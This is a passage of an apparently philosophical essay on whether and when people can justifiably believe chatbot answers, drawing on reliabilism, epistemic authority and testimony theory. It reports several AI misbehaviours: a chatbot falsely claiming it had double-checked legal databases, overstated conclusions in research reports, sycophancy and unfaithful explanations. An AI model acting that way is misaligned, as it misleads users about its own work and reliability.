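He doubts that either disclosure or an accuracy figure would solve the user's problem. Knowing every detail of a chatbot wouldn't let someone work out how likely its next answer was to be true. An overall accuracy figure would depend on the product, the topic, the wording of the question and the date, since companies keep adjusting their systems. So he treats a chatbot's answer like a claim on an unfamiliar website and goes through five methods people use to assess such claims. He had discussed these methods in a 2009 paper about trusting Wikipedia.

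People often believe a claim because it comes from an authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be an authority because it has no concern for whether its output is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such speech bullshit, which differs from lying because a liar keeps track of the truth. On Magnus's account, a language model represents how people talk about things and has no independent connection to the things themselves. If you ask it for a chess move, its answer can reflect gossip about chess from its training text as well as the rules, so it might suggest an illegal move or offer an anecdote about Bobby Fischer.

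Magnus acknowledges a counterexample, in which researchers trained a model only on records of games of Othello, the board game, and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that a chatbot's training text also includes the history of the game and analysis of Shakespeare's play, any of which could cause it to make mistakes. He also gives the example of two American lawyers who got in trouble in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT answered that it had double-checked the legal databases, which it could not consult.

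Style is also a clue to whether a writer knows the subject, since someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics. But a language model learns to imitate expert prose whether or not the content is right, so a convincing style is now weak evidence of knowledge.

A reader can also ask whether the claim is plausible. Magnus tried this with the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label from the philosophy of science that he has used in a handful of his papers. ChatGPT once told him that the name came from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who doesn't know the thesis can see that Popper and Lewis are wrong, because the name doesn't include them. Magnus accepts that a reader can reject answers this way, but he doesn't think she can accept an answer because it sounds plausible. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible, that can be reason enough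 to believe it. A plausible guess is not, and according to Magnus, a chatbot doesn't distinguish between asserting and guessing.

His fourth method, which he calls calibration, is to spot-check a source on what you already know and trust it on the rest if it does well. This makes sense with an ordinary source, because it would be a coincidence if its knowledge ran out exactly where yours did. ChatGPT did badly here too. When Magnus asked about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis at the start of a conversation, it said it had no information, which was reasonable. When he instead asked first about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic concerning the consequences of scientific mistakes, and then about how the thesis related to it, ChatGPT wrote several paragraphs that were often terrible. Its account of inductive risk could be pretty good, so a user who knew that subject would have gained confidence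 in the chatbot just before it went wrong.

The last method is sampling, or believing only what several sources agree on. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT to confirm its own citations did something like this. Checking the chatbot against traditional sources would be better, but Magnus wonders why someone who does that would need the chatbot. He also expects that most people who want a quick answer won't bother to check.

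Magnus doesn't claim to have proved that nobody should trust a chatbot. He allows that there may be other methods and that people can combine the five. His advice, adapted from the sociologist Harry Collins, is not to trust chatbots without a reason you can explain clearly. A reliabilist could accept all of this and still hold that some users have justified beliefs.

### What search and citations have changed

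The James-Rudner-Douglas example worked on ChatGPT 3.5 throughout 2023, according to a footnote in Magnus's paper. Many chatbots can now search the web, so it is no longer generally true that they can't consult sources.

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested how much web search helps. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, including 62 from US drug labels. Without searching, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got 23% of a set of open questions right. With its usual web search, it got 93.5% right, excluding questions it declined to answer.

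In 54% of the cases where Luna searched, however, it opened no page and answered from the short extracts in the search results. In August 2026, the researchers asked it whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It received 18 search results, opened none of them, and answered yes with a citation to PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. The researchers also gave Luna and six open-model set-ups the same search results. Answers based only on the extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened a page and cited it. Errors may be more common in ordinary use than these figures suggest, because most of the prompts required a fixed form of answer, which made Luna less likely to endorse false claims.

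Schneider's claim that citations come after the fact is now only partly true. If a model opens a page before writing its answer, the page is part of its input and may well have shaped the answer. But when models gave out-of-date answers to questions that asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations led to pages that contradicted the answer, so the answer is very unlikely to have come from those pages. Such cases were rare, and only 6 of 694 citations contradicted an up-to-date answer. Other researchers have found more problems. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, report that 30.6% of the citations they examined distorted their sources, a broader fault than contradicting them. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared 14 models and found that the links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but that the accuracy of the cited claims was the weakest point for every provider.

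Citations give the woman a way to check the answer that Magnus's readers of 2023 lacked. If the chatbot links to the leaflet for her medicine, she can open it and see whether it mentions the other medicine. Her belief then rests on the leaflet, and neither Schneider's argument nor Magnus's counts against it. Magnus's question about why she would consult the chatbot at all also has an answer, since the chatbot found the leaflet. But users rarely check the cited pages, as Seo and colleagues point out. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of which answers people prefer, found that they favour answers with more references. For someone who doesn't open the links, citations only add to the answer's expert-looking style.

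Magnus's point about guessing and asserting has held up fairly well. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied seven systems that search for documents and write reports with citations. They used language models to pick out each report's main conclusions, gather evidence for and against them from the cited documents, and judge whether the conclusions went further than the evidence. For every system, on every set of questions, at least 22% of conclusions were materially too strong. For Google's Gemini Deep Research, the figure was between 85% and 93%. But at least 36% of the conclusions from Luna and Sol, a larger model from the same family, showed no overstatement. A confident tone is still poor evidence that a claim is well supported. But if some systems overstate much less than others, the fault probably isn't inherent in language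 models, although Magnus's account implies that it is.

His worry about spot-checks also still holds, because a chatbot that answers hard questions correctly may still fail easy ones. Most of the severe failures in Walters and colleagues' study involved sport, even though the answer was usually in the first line of a player's Wikipedia page. A user who had watched a chatbot handle the drug-label questions, which required reading long, complicated documents, would naturally expect it to know which club a footballer plays for. Spot-checks are still useful for judging further questions of the same kind.

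Walters and colleagues also found some support for Magnus's view of sampling. For seven of the nine types of failure, questions on which Luna failed in normal use were more likely to cause failures in the controlled test of Luna and the open models. Two chatbots that agree are therefore less independent as sources than they appear. Disagreement between them would still be a useful warning, and checking for it would take the woman only a minute.

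Search makes less difference to Magnus's claim that a chatbot has no concern for truth. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies* (2025), still doubt that language models have anything like beliefs, though they mention that the philosophers Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne think advanced ones probably do. For the sake of argument, they accept that users can treat a chatbot's output as a "quasi-assertion", reading it as if someone had made a claim about the world and then deciding whether to believe it. If so, the chatbot's lack of beliefs doesn't settle whether to believe its output. Passengers reasonably rely on a railway timetable, which has no concern for truth either. Magnus could answer that the people who compile the timetable care whether it is right, but then the question is whether the people behind the chatbot take similar care.

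People who deal with experts may not need methods as strong as those Magnus seeks. *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026) argues that novices can gain knowledge from experts, although that knowledge doesn't rest on the criteria they use to choose between experts. The criteria extend a trust that people already have. This would explain how a patient can reasonably believe her doctor after only a glance at the certificates on the wall. The account may not help someone who is deciding whether to trust chatbots at all, because she may have no reasonable trust in them to extend.

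Magnus left room for methods beyond his five, and *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes one, a "reliance certificate", for cases where nobody can check the answer. The certificate uses tests of a model's behaviour to grade the support for a particular recommendation. The grade depends on whether the support holds throughout the situation, only in some more specific versions of it, or beyond it. For the woman, this might mean testing whether the chatbot still answers yes when told her age, her doses and her kidney disease. If it did, she would have a reason to rely on the answer, and she could explain that reason clearly, as Magnus asks. But a chatbot that had learned something false about the two medicines might wrongly answer yes every time.

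## The view that proven reliability is enough

According to Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the woman with the two medicines would be justified in believing a chatbot's yes if the chatbot were reliable. Consistency is not enough, because a chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time. Several philosophers have developed Goldman's idea for opaque computer systems, and they generally add that somebody must have shown the system to be reliable.

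Goldman's 1979 version needs some adjustment to fit a chatbot, because he had in mind processes inside the believer's head, such as seeing and remembering. The process in the woman's head is a short inference. She concludes that the medicines are safe together because the chatbot says they are. For inferences, Goldman asked for conditional reliability, meaning that the conclusions are mostly true when the starting beliefs are true. Her starting belief, that the chatbot said yes, is true, so conclusions she reaches this way will be true about as often as the chatbot is right. The two rates can still differ, since she may misread a careful answer or forget to mention a kidney disease that would have changed it.

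### What makes an algorithm reliable

Juan Durán calls his version computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek proposed it in 2018 for computer simulations, which mostly have too many steps for anyone to survey, and *Beyond transparency* extends it to scientific algorithms in general, especially machine learning. On Durán's working definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time. He uses "true" loosely to mean good enough for the purpose at hand. Reliability depends on how often the algorithm would be right across a suitable range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet, so a good record so far isn't enough. A chatbot that had only ever faced easy questions could have a perfect record and still tend to fail on harder ones.

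The definition also requires that people designed, coded and maintained the algorithm with the help of reliability indicators, Durán's name for the methods, practices and knowledge that give reason to consider an algorithm reliable. He compares them to the reasons scientists rely on a microscope: its makers applied the laws of optics, trained people use it, and other scientists accept or reject what those people report seeing. No single indicator is enough to show that an algorithm is reliable, and one that was good in the past can lose its value.

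None of this requires knowing how the algorithm arrived at a particular output, and Durán thinks that knowing this would not justify believing the output. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort people into criminals and non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photos, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.95 on a measure where 1 means perfect separation of the two groups and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, which suggests that the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photos.

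Wu and Zhang could in principle list the facial features and calculations behind each of their network's classifications. That would explain why the network called someone a criminal, but Durán objects that it would give no reason to believe the classification, because justifying the network's output by its own functions is circular. A reason would have to come from outside the network, for instance from criminology, and no accepted theory of crime supports judging people by the curve of their mouths.

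The example shows that transparency isn't enough, but transparency could still be useful, because a list of the features might persuade someone to stop believing the network. Durán allows in a footnote that defenders of explanation methods could find reasons of this sort in what a network attends to.

Durán's view is also stricter than the first part of his definition suggests. If the network classified 95 in 100 new faces correctly, Goldman's original theory would count the resulting beliefs as justified, however odd the method. Durán apparently would not, because the network has no connection with anything researchers know about crime. He would also require more than a high score from a chatbot.

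### Which indicators an outsider could check

Durán sorts the indicators into technical performance, scientific practice and social acceptance. He means them for scientific software, but most also apply to a commercial chatbot.

Durán counts how developers collected and cleaned the data as part of technical performance. Outsiders can check very little of this, because companies disclose less about training data than about almost anything else. Durán also includes the choice of architecture and training settings, since results vary with who tunes a model and how. Outsiders can see the architecture of an open-weight model, but companies usually keep it secret for closed ones.

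Testing is more promising. Durán's list includes benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and validation, which means comparing outputs with data from another source. A pharmacist could ask the chatbot about 300 pairs of medicines, check the answers against a reference book, and count the mistakes. If she wrote the questions herself, she could be fairly sure, at least the first time, that the model had not trained on them. She could also use robustness analysis, one of four sources of reliability that Durán and Formanek listed. She would reword each question, or add an irrelevant detail about the patient, and see whether the answer changed when it shouldn't.

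Another technical indicator is a system's history of successes and failures. Durán gives the Therac-25 as a cautionary example. This radiotherapy machine gave patients radiation overdoses in the 1980s because of faults in its software. Its makers had tested it too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no safety mechanism to catch a software failure. Outsiders know about the chatbot failures that reach the news, such as the invented court cases of 2023, but the company has a much fuller history in its logs and its users' complaints.

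The indicators of scientific practice concern the knowledge that went into the algorithm, including its makers' expertise. Physicians and chemists, as well as programmers, helped develop BenevolentAI, a system for finding new uses for existing drugs. A chatbot company may announce that doctors helped train its model, but an outsider can't tell what the company asked them or whether it acted on their advice.

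Durán also asks whether the algorithm incorporates accepted science. BenevolentAI uses a knowledge graph, a structured map of the relations between diseases, genes and drugs, and in 2020 it identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Durán imagines a version that only finds patterns in data, and argues that researchers should not believe its suggestions until they have fitted them into what they know about the disease and run clinical trials. A chatbot is closer to this imagined version. Its training text contains a great deal of pharmacology, and Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude uses medical concepts internally, but nobody built a theory of drug interactions into it. A conventional interaction checker does well on this indicator because its table of drugs comes from pharmacologists. Web search narrows the gap somewhat when it finds the manufacturer's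 leaflet, since the woman can read it herself.

Social acceptance covers how communities test and debate an algorithm's output. After the baricitinib result, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against other viruses. The team behind the result largely accepted the warning and the limits it set, and further laboratory tests supported the drug. Such debate can also reveal that people have misunderstood an accurate output. Durán cites a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was accurate for the patients in the data, but only because hospitals had treated them more intensively. A doctor would expect the score to assume the same care for everyone.

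Many outsiders scrutinise chatbots in this way too. But in the BenevolentAI case, a community of scientists argued over a single suggestion. A popular chatbot gives many millions of answers a day, nearly all of them to one person in private, and the woman may be the only person who ever sees the yes the chatbot gave her. Anyone who tried to replicate that answer would need the same model version and instructions.

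Outsiders can check many of the indicators that depend on how a chatbot behaves, but they mostly have to take the company's word for those that depend on how it made the chatbot. Durán gives no rule for judging such a mixed record, and he admits that he leaves open how to weigh conflicting indicators.

### The example of AlphaFold2

Scientists already rely on AlphaFold2, an opaque program from Google DeepMind, largely because it has done well in tests. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque systems undermine the trust between researchers on which science depends, since nobody understands everything a neural network has learned. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. He argues that relying on an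 opaque system requires reliability rather than trust, and that researchers must have convincingly established this reliability for the context in question. Other people still need to trust whoever ran the tests. But a tester can run a fair test without understanding the network, so this kind of trust is possible even when nobody can explain the output.

Much of AlphaFold2's reputation comes from CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994. Laboratories determine protein shapes by experiment and hold back the results while entrants make their predictions, so no entrant can have trained on the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold2 won by a wide margin, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as the experiments.

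A general chatbot is much harder to test than AlphaFold2. AlphaFold2 only predicts the positions of a protein's atoms, so a tester can measure how far each prediction is from the position found by experiment. People can ask a chatbot anything, in any words, and earlier parts of the conversation may affect the reply, so testers have no agreed list of questions from which to draw a fair sample. A chatbot's answers are also harder to grade, because an answer about medicines can leave out an important warning even if every sentence in it is true.

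DeepMind published AlphaFold2's program and weights, so biologists can keep using an unchanged version that others have tested. The program gives each part of a prediction a confidence score, and parts with low scores tend to have larger errors. But AlphaFold2 is reliable only for certain tasks. Its success at predicting the shapes of natural proteins doesn't show that it can predict the effect of a single mutation.

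Some uses of a chatbot are closer to the protein case. Common medicines are limited in number, and pharmacists have reference works on how they interact. A tester wouldn't need to worry much about whether the model had memorised those works, because they contain the information the woman wants. A chatbot could therefore meet Ortmann's condition for drug interactions while failing it for legal advice.

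### Can a reliable chatbot be an authority?

In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald argues that AI systems can be authorities, much as good doctors are to most patients, who normally take their word. An epistemic authority is usually defined as someone who knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice does. If language models have no beliefs, they know nothing, so by that definition they can't be authorities. Yet people's dealings with chatbots resemble a novice's with an expert in many ways. According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald sees three ways to resolve this conflict: denying that the models are authorities, granting that they have something like beliefs, or changing the definition.

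Hauswald redefines deferring to a chatbot as treating its outputs as signs of what is true, strong enough for the user to adopt the beliefs they suggest. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably related to the truth, so his account is close to reliabilism.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition is too broad. It would make tree rings an authority, because their number reliably indicates a tree's age. Hauswald could reserve the word for sources that answer questions on a whole subject, but then reliability alone would no longer make something an authority. Bell also doubts that a new definition helps anyone choose between two chatbots that disagree. He would rather reason about chatbots as if they were human witnesses and ask what one would ask about rival experts, such as how good their track records are, whether others agree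 with them, and what might bias them.

Mizrahi rejects Hauswald's conclusion altogether. He thinks that if language models are bullshit machines in Frankfurt's sense, meaning that they produce statements without concern for truth, their outputs deserve no epistemic respect. He also argues that a system that can't be held accountable can't be an authority, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly accurate chatbot.

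Hauswald replied in early 2026 with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, the online journal that had published Mizrahi's article. It is a good question, because Frankfurt defined bullshit by the speaker's attitude, and a bullshitter may still be right most of the time. A student who doesn't care whether her essays are true, but copies from good textbooks to earn high marks, will write mostly accurate essays because her teachers care about accuracy. Similarly, a chatbot with no concern for truth can learn to give true answers if raters and tests reward them, although it will also learn to flatter if the raters reward flattery. To show that chatbots are unreliable, Mizrahi needs evidence about their error rates, which the charge of bullshit doesn't supply.

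Wyatt proposes in a talk that philosophers should judge AI bullshit by the quality of the outputs instead of the speaker's attitude. That would restore the link between bullshit and unreliability, but people would then have to examine a chatbot's outputs before calling it a bullshit machine, and a chatbot with good enough outputs would not count as one.

People can also learn from bullshit when they can check it for themselves. Landes, in *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (2025), contrasts a remark about Monet's *Haystacks* with a friend's claim to have slept three hours. Someone who hears the remark can look at the painting and see that it has merit, even if the speaker was bluffing, but can't check the friend's claim in this way. The woman's question is more like the claim about sleep, since looking at two boxes of pills won't show her how they interact.

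Other philosophers accept that AI systems can be highly accurate but deny that they are experts. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems don't have. They suggest that a person who uses such a system well can form a hybrid agent with it that is an expert. The system alone can have only a weak kind of authority, in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, the University of Zurich's announcement of the paper. Majszak and Sartori, in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), answer a similar attack by arguing that an AI system could be a source of authority without being an expert, and that in any case something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. The woman doesn't have to settle this dispute, because if the chatbot is reliable about medicines, she has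 a reason to believe it whether or not it is an expert.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Suppose the woman half remembers that a friend felt ill after taking the same two medicines. She could count this against the chatbot's yes, or she could set it aside because the chatbot is more reliable than she is. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* (2021) defends the second option for human experts, arguing that people should typically defer to them without using any of their own reasons about the subject. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, uses the name "AI preemptionism" for the corresponding view about machines, on which the output of a recognised artificial authority replaces the user's own reasons.

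The main argument for replacement appeals to track records. In an invented example, the chatbot is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, the woman's hunches are right on 60%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 41% of the questions, and the chatbot will be right in about 93% of those disagreements. She will be right 95% of the time if she always follows the chatbot, but only 77.5% of the time if she sides with herself in half of the disagreements.

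But someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would not overrule the chatbot so often. When her hunch went against its answer, she would lower her confidence in that answer from 95% to about 93% and still believe it. She would change her mind only when she had stronger evidence than a hunch. If a leaflet that is right 99% of the time warns against the combination, and yes and no were equally likely to begin with, the chance that the chatbot's yes is correct drops to about 16%. A perfect reasoner therefore never does worse by weighing. The argument for replacement depends on people weighing evidence poorly, which is a reasonable worry when someone sets a half-remembered story against a well-tested source.

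Lange nevertheless rejects replacement. A system with an excellent record can seem infallible, so users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. They may also struggle to notice its errors, because it shows no hesitation and may shape much of what they read. And someone who replaces her own reasons with a bare verdict is left with no reasons. This last point applies less to chatbots than to a program that only labels X-rays, because chatbots readily offer reasons, although those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

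Lange thinks users should defer to the system by default, except in four situations. The question may lie outside the field in which someone has validated the system, or there may be evidence of bias or recurring errors. A comparably reliable authority may disagree, as when a pharmacist objects to the combination. Or the user may know something that the system probably didn't consider, such as a kidney disease that the woman never mentioned. Lange presents this as weighing, but it works more like replacement with exceptions, because users defer whenever none of the four applies.

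The requirement of a validated field probably excludes most uses of a general chatbot, because people can ask it about anything, whereas a medical imaging system has a stated purpose. Lange concludes that few current AI systems qualify for deference, and says that the closest are narrow ones, such as imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical trials and give clinicians a way to question odd results.

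### Reliable at what?

Calling a chatbot reliable means little unless we specify which process is reliable. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out this difficulty in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, Smith looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. Her belief that it is a maple comes from seeing, but also, more specifically, from seeing something nearby in good light and from recognising a tree by its leaves. Each of these processes has its own success rate, and reliabilism has no rule for choosing which rate determines whether she is justified. Conee and Feldman asked for a rule that was principled, gave sensible verdicts and stayed true to the spirit of reliabilism, and argued that nobody had found one.

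The woman with the medicines is in the same position. A single detail, such as whether the chatbot had just searched the web, can greatly change the success rate. In Walters and colleagues' test on recently changed facts, GPT-5.6 Luna did very well with its usual search and badly without it. Whether someone who asks Luna such a question is using a good process or a terrible one therefore depends on whether the description of the process includes the search.

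The narrowest description doesn't help, because it would cover only her question, in those words, on that day. Its success rate would be 100% if the answer was true and 0% if it was false, so lucky guesses would count as justified and even careful mistakes would not. The broadest description, believing what a screen displays, would group her chatbot with pocket calculators and spam, which differ widely in reliability.

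James Beebe suggested in 2004 that the right class is, roughly, the broadest one within which no further detail affects the success rate. Whether a question is about drugs probably affects the rate, while the day of the week probably doesn't. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected in 2013 that some further detail will nearly always separate the true answers from the false ones, so the class keeps shrinking until the rate is 100% or 0% again. In practice, a user can apply Beebe's idea to only those details she could know before finding out whether the answer is true. This doesn't solve the philosophical problem, which also faces internalists who cite the chatbot's good record, since they have to decide which past answers belong to that record.

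Durán notes that an algorithm may be only locally reliable. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the US market, although reporters found that IBM's claims for it were inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched the best judgement of local doctors. The local doctors may have been wrong in some of these cases, but a hospital outside the US would still have been unwise to rely on the American results. Medicines also differ in name and availability between countries, so a chatbot's record with American drug labels may be a weaker guide for a patient in Greece than she would expect.

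Anyone who calls a chatbot reliable should therefore be ready to say which version they mean, whether it searched, what kind of questions it answered, and how often it was right. An overall figure can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 70% of questions about rare drug combinations and 95% of all others. If the drug questions make up one in a hundred, they lower its overall score by only a quarter of a percentage point.

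More specific claims require more testing. If a tester draws 300 questions at random from some class and the chatbot answers them all correctly, she can say with 95% confidence that its error rate for that class is below about 1%. Doing the same for each of twenty groups of medicines would take 6,000 questions, and testing the chatbot both with and without search would double that. One dangerous answer in a hundred may still be too many. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 questions per class without an error, or 120,000 in all. A company could automate the questioning of its own model, but somebody would first have to establish the right answers.

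## The view that it matters who answers for a chatbot and who controls it

Suppose a company did all this testing and showed that its chatbot made fewer than one mistake in a thousand on questions about medicines. A reliabilist would have few questions left. Some philosophers would still want to know whether anyone takes responsibility for the chatbot's answers, as a pharmacist does for hers. Others worry that the chatbot's owner can change what many millions of people read.

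### The testimony gap

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a machine's statement can justify a belief only if at least one person accepts responsibility for it. They start from the view, shared by most ethicists, that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. They hold this view because they think responsibility makes sense only for beings that could feel remorse or suffer punishment. People recognise remorse in faces and voices, they argue, and nobody would know how to tell whether something that looks like a filing cabinet felt any. They admit that this reasoning is controversial, but their argument would work with any other reason for the same conclusion.

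Sparrow and Flenady draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that speakers take on commitments when they assert something. Someone who says that an object is pure copper commits herself to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium, and other people may ask for her reasons. She must also act accordingly. Brandom gives the example of a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run. The child has produced the sentence without meaning it. If speakers must answer for their assertions, and machines can't answer for anything, then machines can't assert. Sparrow and Flenady call this the testimony gap, after the "responsibility gap" that ethicists discuss when a machine does harm and no human seems to be to blame.

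They conclude that a machine's outputs are worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for the machine. They think people overlook this because somebody has nearly always vouched already. For example, a nurse who believes a thermometer is really relying on the people who made and tested it.

"Worthless" seems too strong, even by Brandom's standards. He imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. The parrot doesn't know that red things can't be green, but Brandom accepts that a listener who knows how reliable the bird is can infer that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to the parrot's squawks. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer about medicines is evidence for a user who knows that it is reliable on the subject. She doesn't have anyone else's word for it, so she alone is responsible for relying on the answer.

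How much the woman with the medicines loses by this depends on what she knows. If she got her answer from a pharmacist and a friend challenges it, she can send the friend to the pharmacist, who has to defend the answer or withdraw it. If she got it from a chatbot, she has to defend it herself. A user who has studied the chatbot's test results could do that quite well, but most users haven't, and they most need somebody to vouch for the answer.

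Sparrow and Flenady don't require the person who vouches for a machine to explain how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched it over time and found it reliable. But if people dispute its output, she can't defend herself by citing the machine, because that excuses her without justifying the claim. The community decides who is fit to vouch, and it can change its mind, much as later judges can overturn a precedent. For this reason, they think people can plaster over the gap but never close it. They also warn against just picking someone to blame. A hospital would treat a doctor unfairly if it made her answer for outputs she couldn't check.

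### Can anyone vouch for a system nobody understands?

Koskinen's argument about scientists' tools suggests that nobody can properly vouch for an opaque system. She draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance: people you trust can betray you, while things you rely on can only disappoint you. Scientists have to trust one another because nobody in a large collaboration can check everyone else's work. They have always used instruments they didn't understand, but somebody else understood those instruments and could take responsibility for them, which isn't the case with a neural network.

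One of Koskinen's examples is a small printed patch of psychedelic colours that Tom Brown and his colleagues designed to confuse image classifiers. When they placed the patch in a scene, the classifiers labelled the scene a toaster, whatever else was in it. The researchers had a theory about why the patch worked, but the reason isn't entirely clear. Before they discovered this weakness, no developer could have warned users about it.

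She is also concerned about value judgements that nobody can account for. A system that answers questions about medicines has to balance the risk of reassuring people who are in danger against the risk of alarming people who are not. A pharmacist can say how they balance these risks and why, whereas training may have given a chatbot a balance that nobody chose.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees with Koskinen that science needs trust between people, but denies that opacity rules out such trust. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's from a brain scan. She can point to the plaques on the scan, describe her training and cite her record, but she can't guarantee that nothing else influenced her, because much of her thinking is hidden from her. If trust required such a guarantee, nobody could trust any scientist.

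According to Peters, developers can give similar support for an opaque system. They can use software to estimate which features of the input mattered most, then hide those features and see whether performance drops. They can also change one detail and see whether the output changes. He asks them to make sure that a system is accurate, validated by AI experts, designed with help from scientists, and monitored, and that explanations of its outputs are plausible and sufficiently faithful. In an earlier reply, Peters attributed Koskinen's pessimism partly to internalist assumptions.

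He also objects that her view would let developers avoid responsibility by pointing out that their systems are opaque. Koskinen replies that developers can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building a tool for which they can't take informed epistemic responsibility. For example, a company might be held liable for a chatbot's wrong answer even if it can't give anyone a good reason to believe the chatbot's next answer.

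Peters seems right that full transparency is too much to ask. But chatbots may not meet his condition that explanations be faithful, since Chen and colleagues found that models' explanations usually omitted the hint that had changed their answer. Peters concedes that explanation methods may still need much improvement. His examples are also systems that do one task, such as classifying images. A developer could test a chatbot thoroughly on drug interactions and take informed responsibility for those answers, just as Ortmann thinks researchers can establish that AlphaFold2 is reliable for particular tasks. But it is hard to see how anyone could do this for every question a user might ask.

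### Between a witness and a thermometer

In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) propose a category between a person's testimony and an instrument's output, which they call quasi-testimony. They give the example of an airport announcement. Passengers learn the gate number in the same way whether an employee or a computer reads it out, so it would be odd to call one an assertion and the other mere noise. They define a machine's words as quasi-testimony if its makers designed it to produce them in a way that sufficiently resembles testimony, and if the words conform to a standard similar to the one that would apply to a human speaker in that situation.

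The philosopher Sanford Goldberg objects that the makers of a thermometer vouch for it only in general, not for the reading of 38.2°C that a father gets when he takes his daughter's temperature. Freiman and Miller answer with a story in which a policeman asks a paperboy how his wife is. The question passes through two other people to the wife, and the answer, "She's fine", comes back the same way. The paperboy is responsible only for passing the message on accurately, yet he has testified. A company could likewise take responsibility for how its chatbot produces answers without having seen a particular answer.

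Chatbots easily meet the first half of the definition, since their answers resemble testimony far more closely than airport announcements do. The second half is harder to meet, because training can make a chatbot sycophantic, and a sycophantic answer doesn't meet the standard for a human adviser. An airport's operators, by contrast, want its announcements to be correct and have no reason to flatter passengers.

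Makers can also use machines to mislead people. Freiman and Miller learned from an engineer that when an automated voice tells a caller she is third in line, the designers may have chosen that number to keep her from hanging up.

According to Coeckelbergh's *AI and Epistemic Agency* (2025), Freiman has since proposed a separate category, "technology-based belief", for what people learn from chatbots. It differs from testimony because no human is the source, and from what people learn from instruments because it comes in ordinary language.

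Jennifer Lackey's case of the consistent liar is a useful test of these views. Bertha has a brain lesion that makes her mistake each kind of animal for another. When she sees a deer, for example, she believes it is a horse. Surgery has altered her speech so that whenever she means to report a horse, she reports a deer. Her statements about these animals are always true, even though her beliefs about them are always false. Lackey concludes that people can gain knowledge from a speaker who doesn't have it, because what matters is whether the speaker's statements are reliable.

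If Lackey is right, a chatbot's lack of beliefs is no reason to reject what it says. But Bertha's case doesn't refute Sparrow and Flenady, because Bertha is a person, and someone who caught her lying could demand an explanation. Lackey herself thinks that only persons can testify. However, being answerable doesn't make Bertha's statements true. A listener who found out about the surgery would have good reason to stop trusting her as a person but keep believing what she says about deer.

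In his 2009 review of Lackey's *Learning from Words*, Faulkner accepts that people can learn from Bertha, but only as they learn from a thermometer, by having evidence that the source is reliable. In his view, testimony passes on knowledge that somebody already has. Lackey's other well-known example is Stella, a creationist who doesn't believe that humans evolved from *Homo erectus* but teaches it to her class because the evidence supports it. According to Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, Lackey holds that Stella's pupils know this even though Stella does not. Faulkner agrees that they know it, but thinks their knowledge comes from the scientists whose findings she passes on.

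A chatbot that accurately reports the manufacturer's leaflet is like Stella, because the people who wrote the leaflet knew whether the medicines were safe together. But chatbots also combine their sources into statements that none of the sources made. Oumi, an AI start-up, examined AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above search results. Of the correct answers, 56% were not supported by the pages Google linked, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). When an answer lacks such support, there may be no earlier source who knew it was true. The woman would then need evidence that the system is reliable, or a company willing to answer for it.

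### Can the company answer for it?

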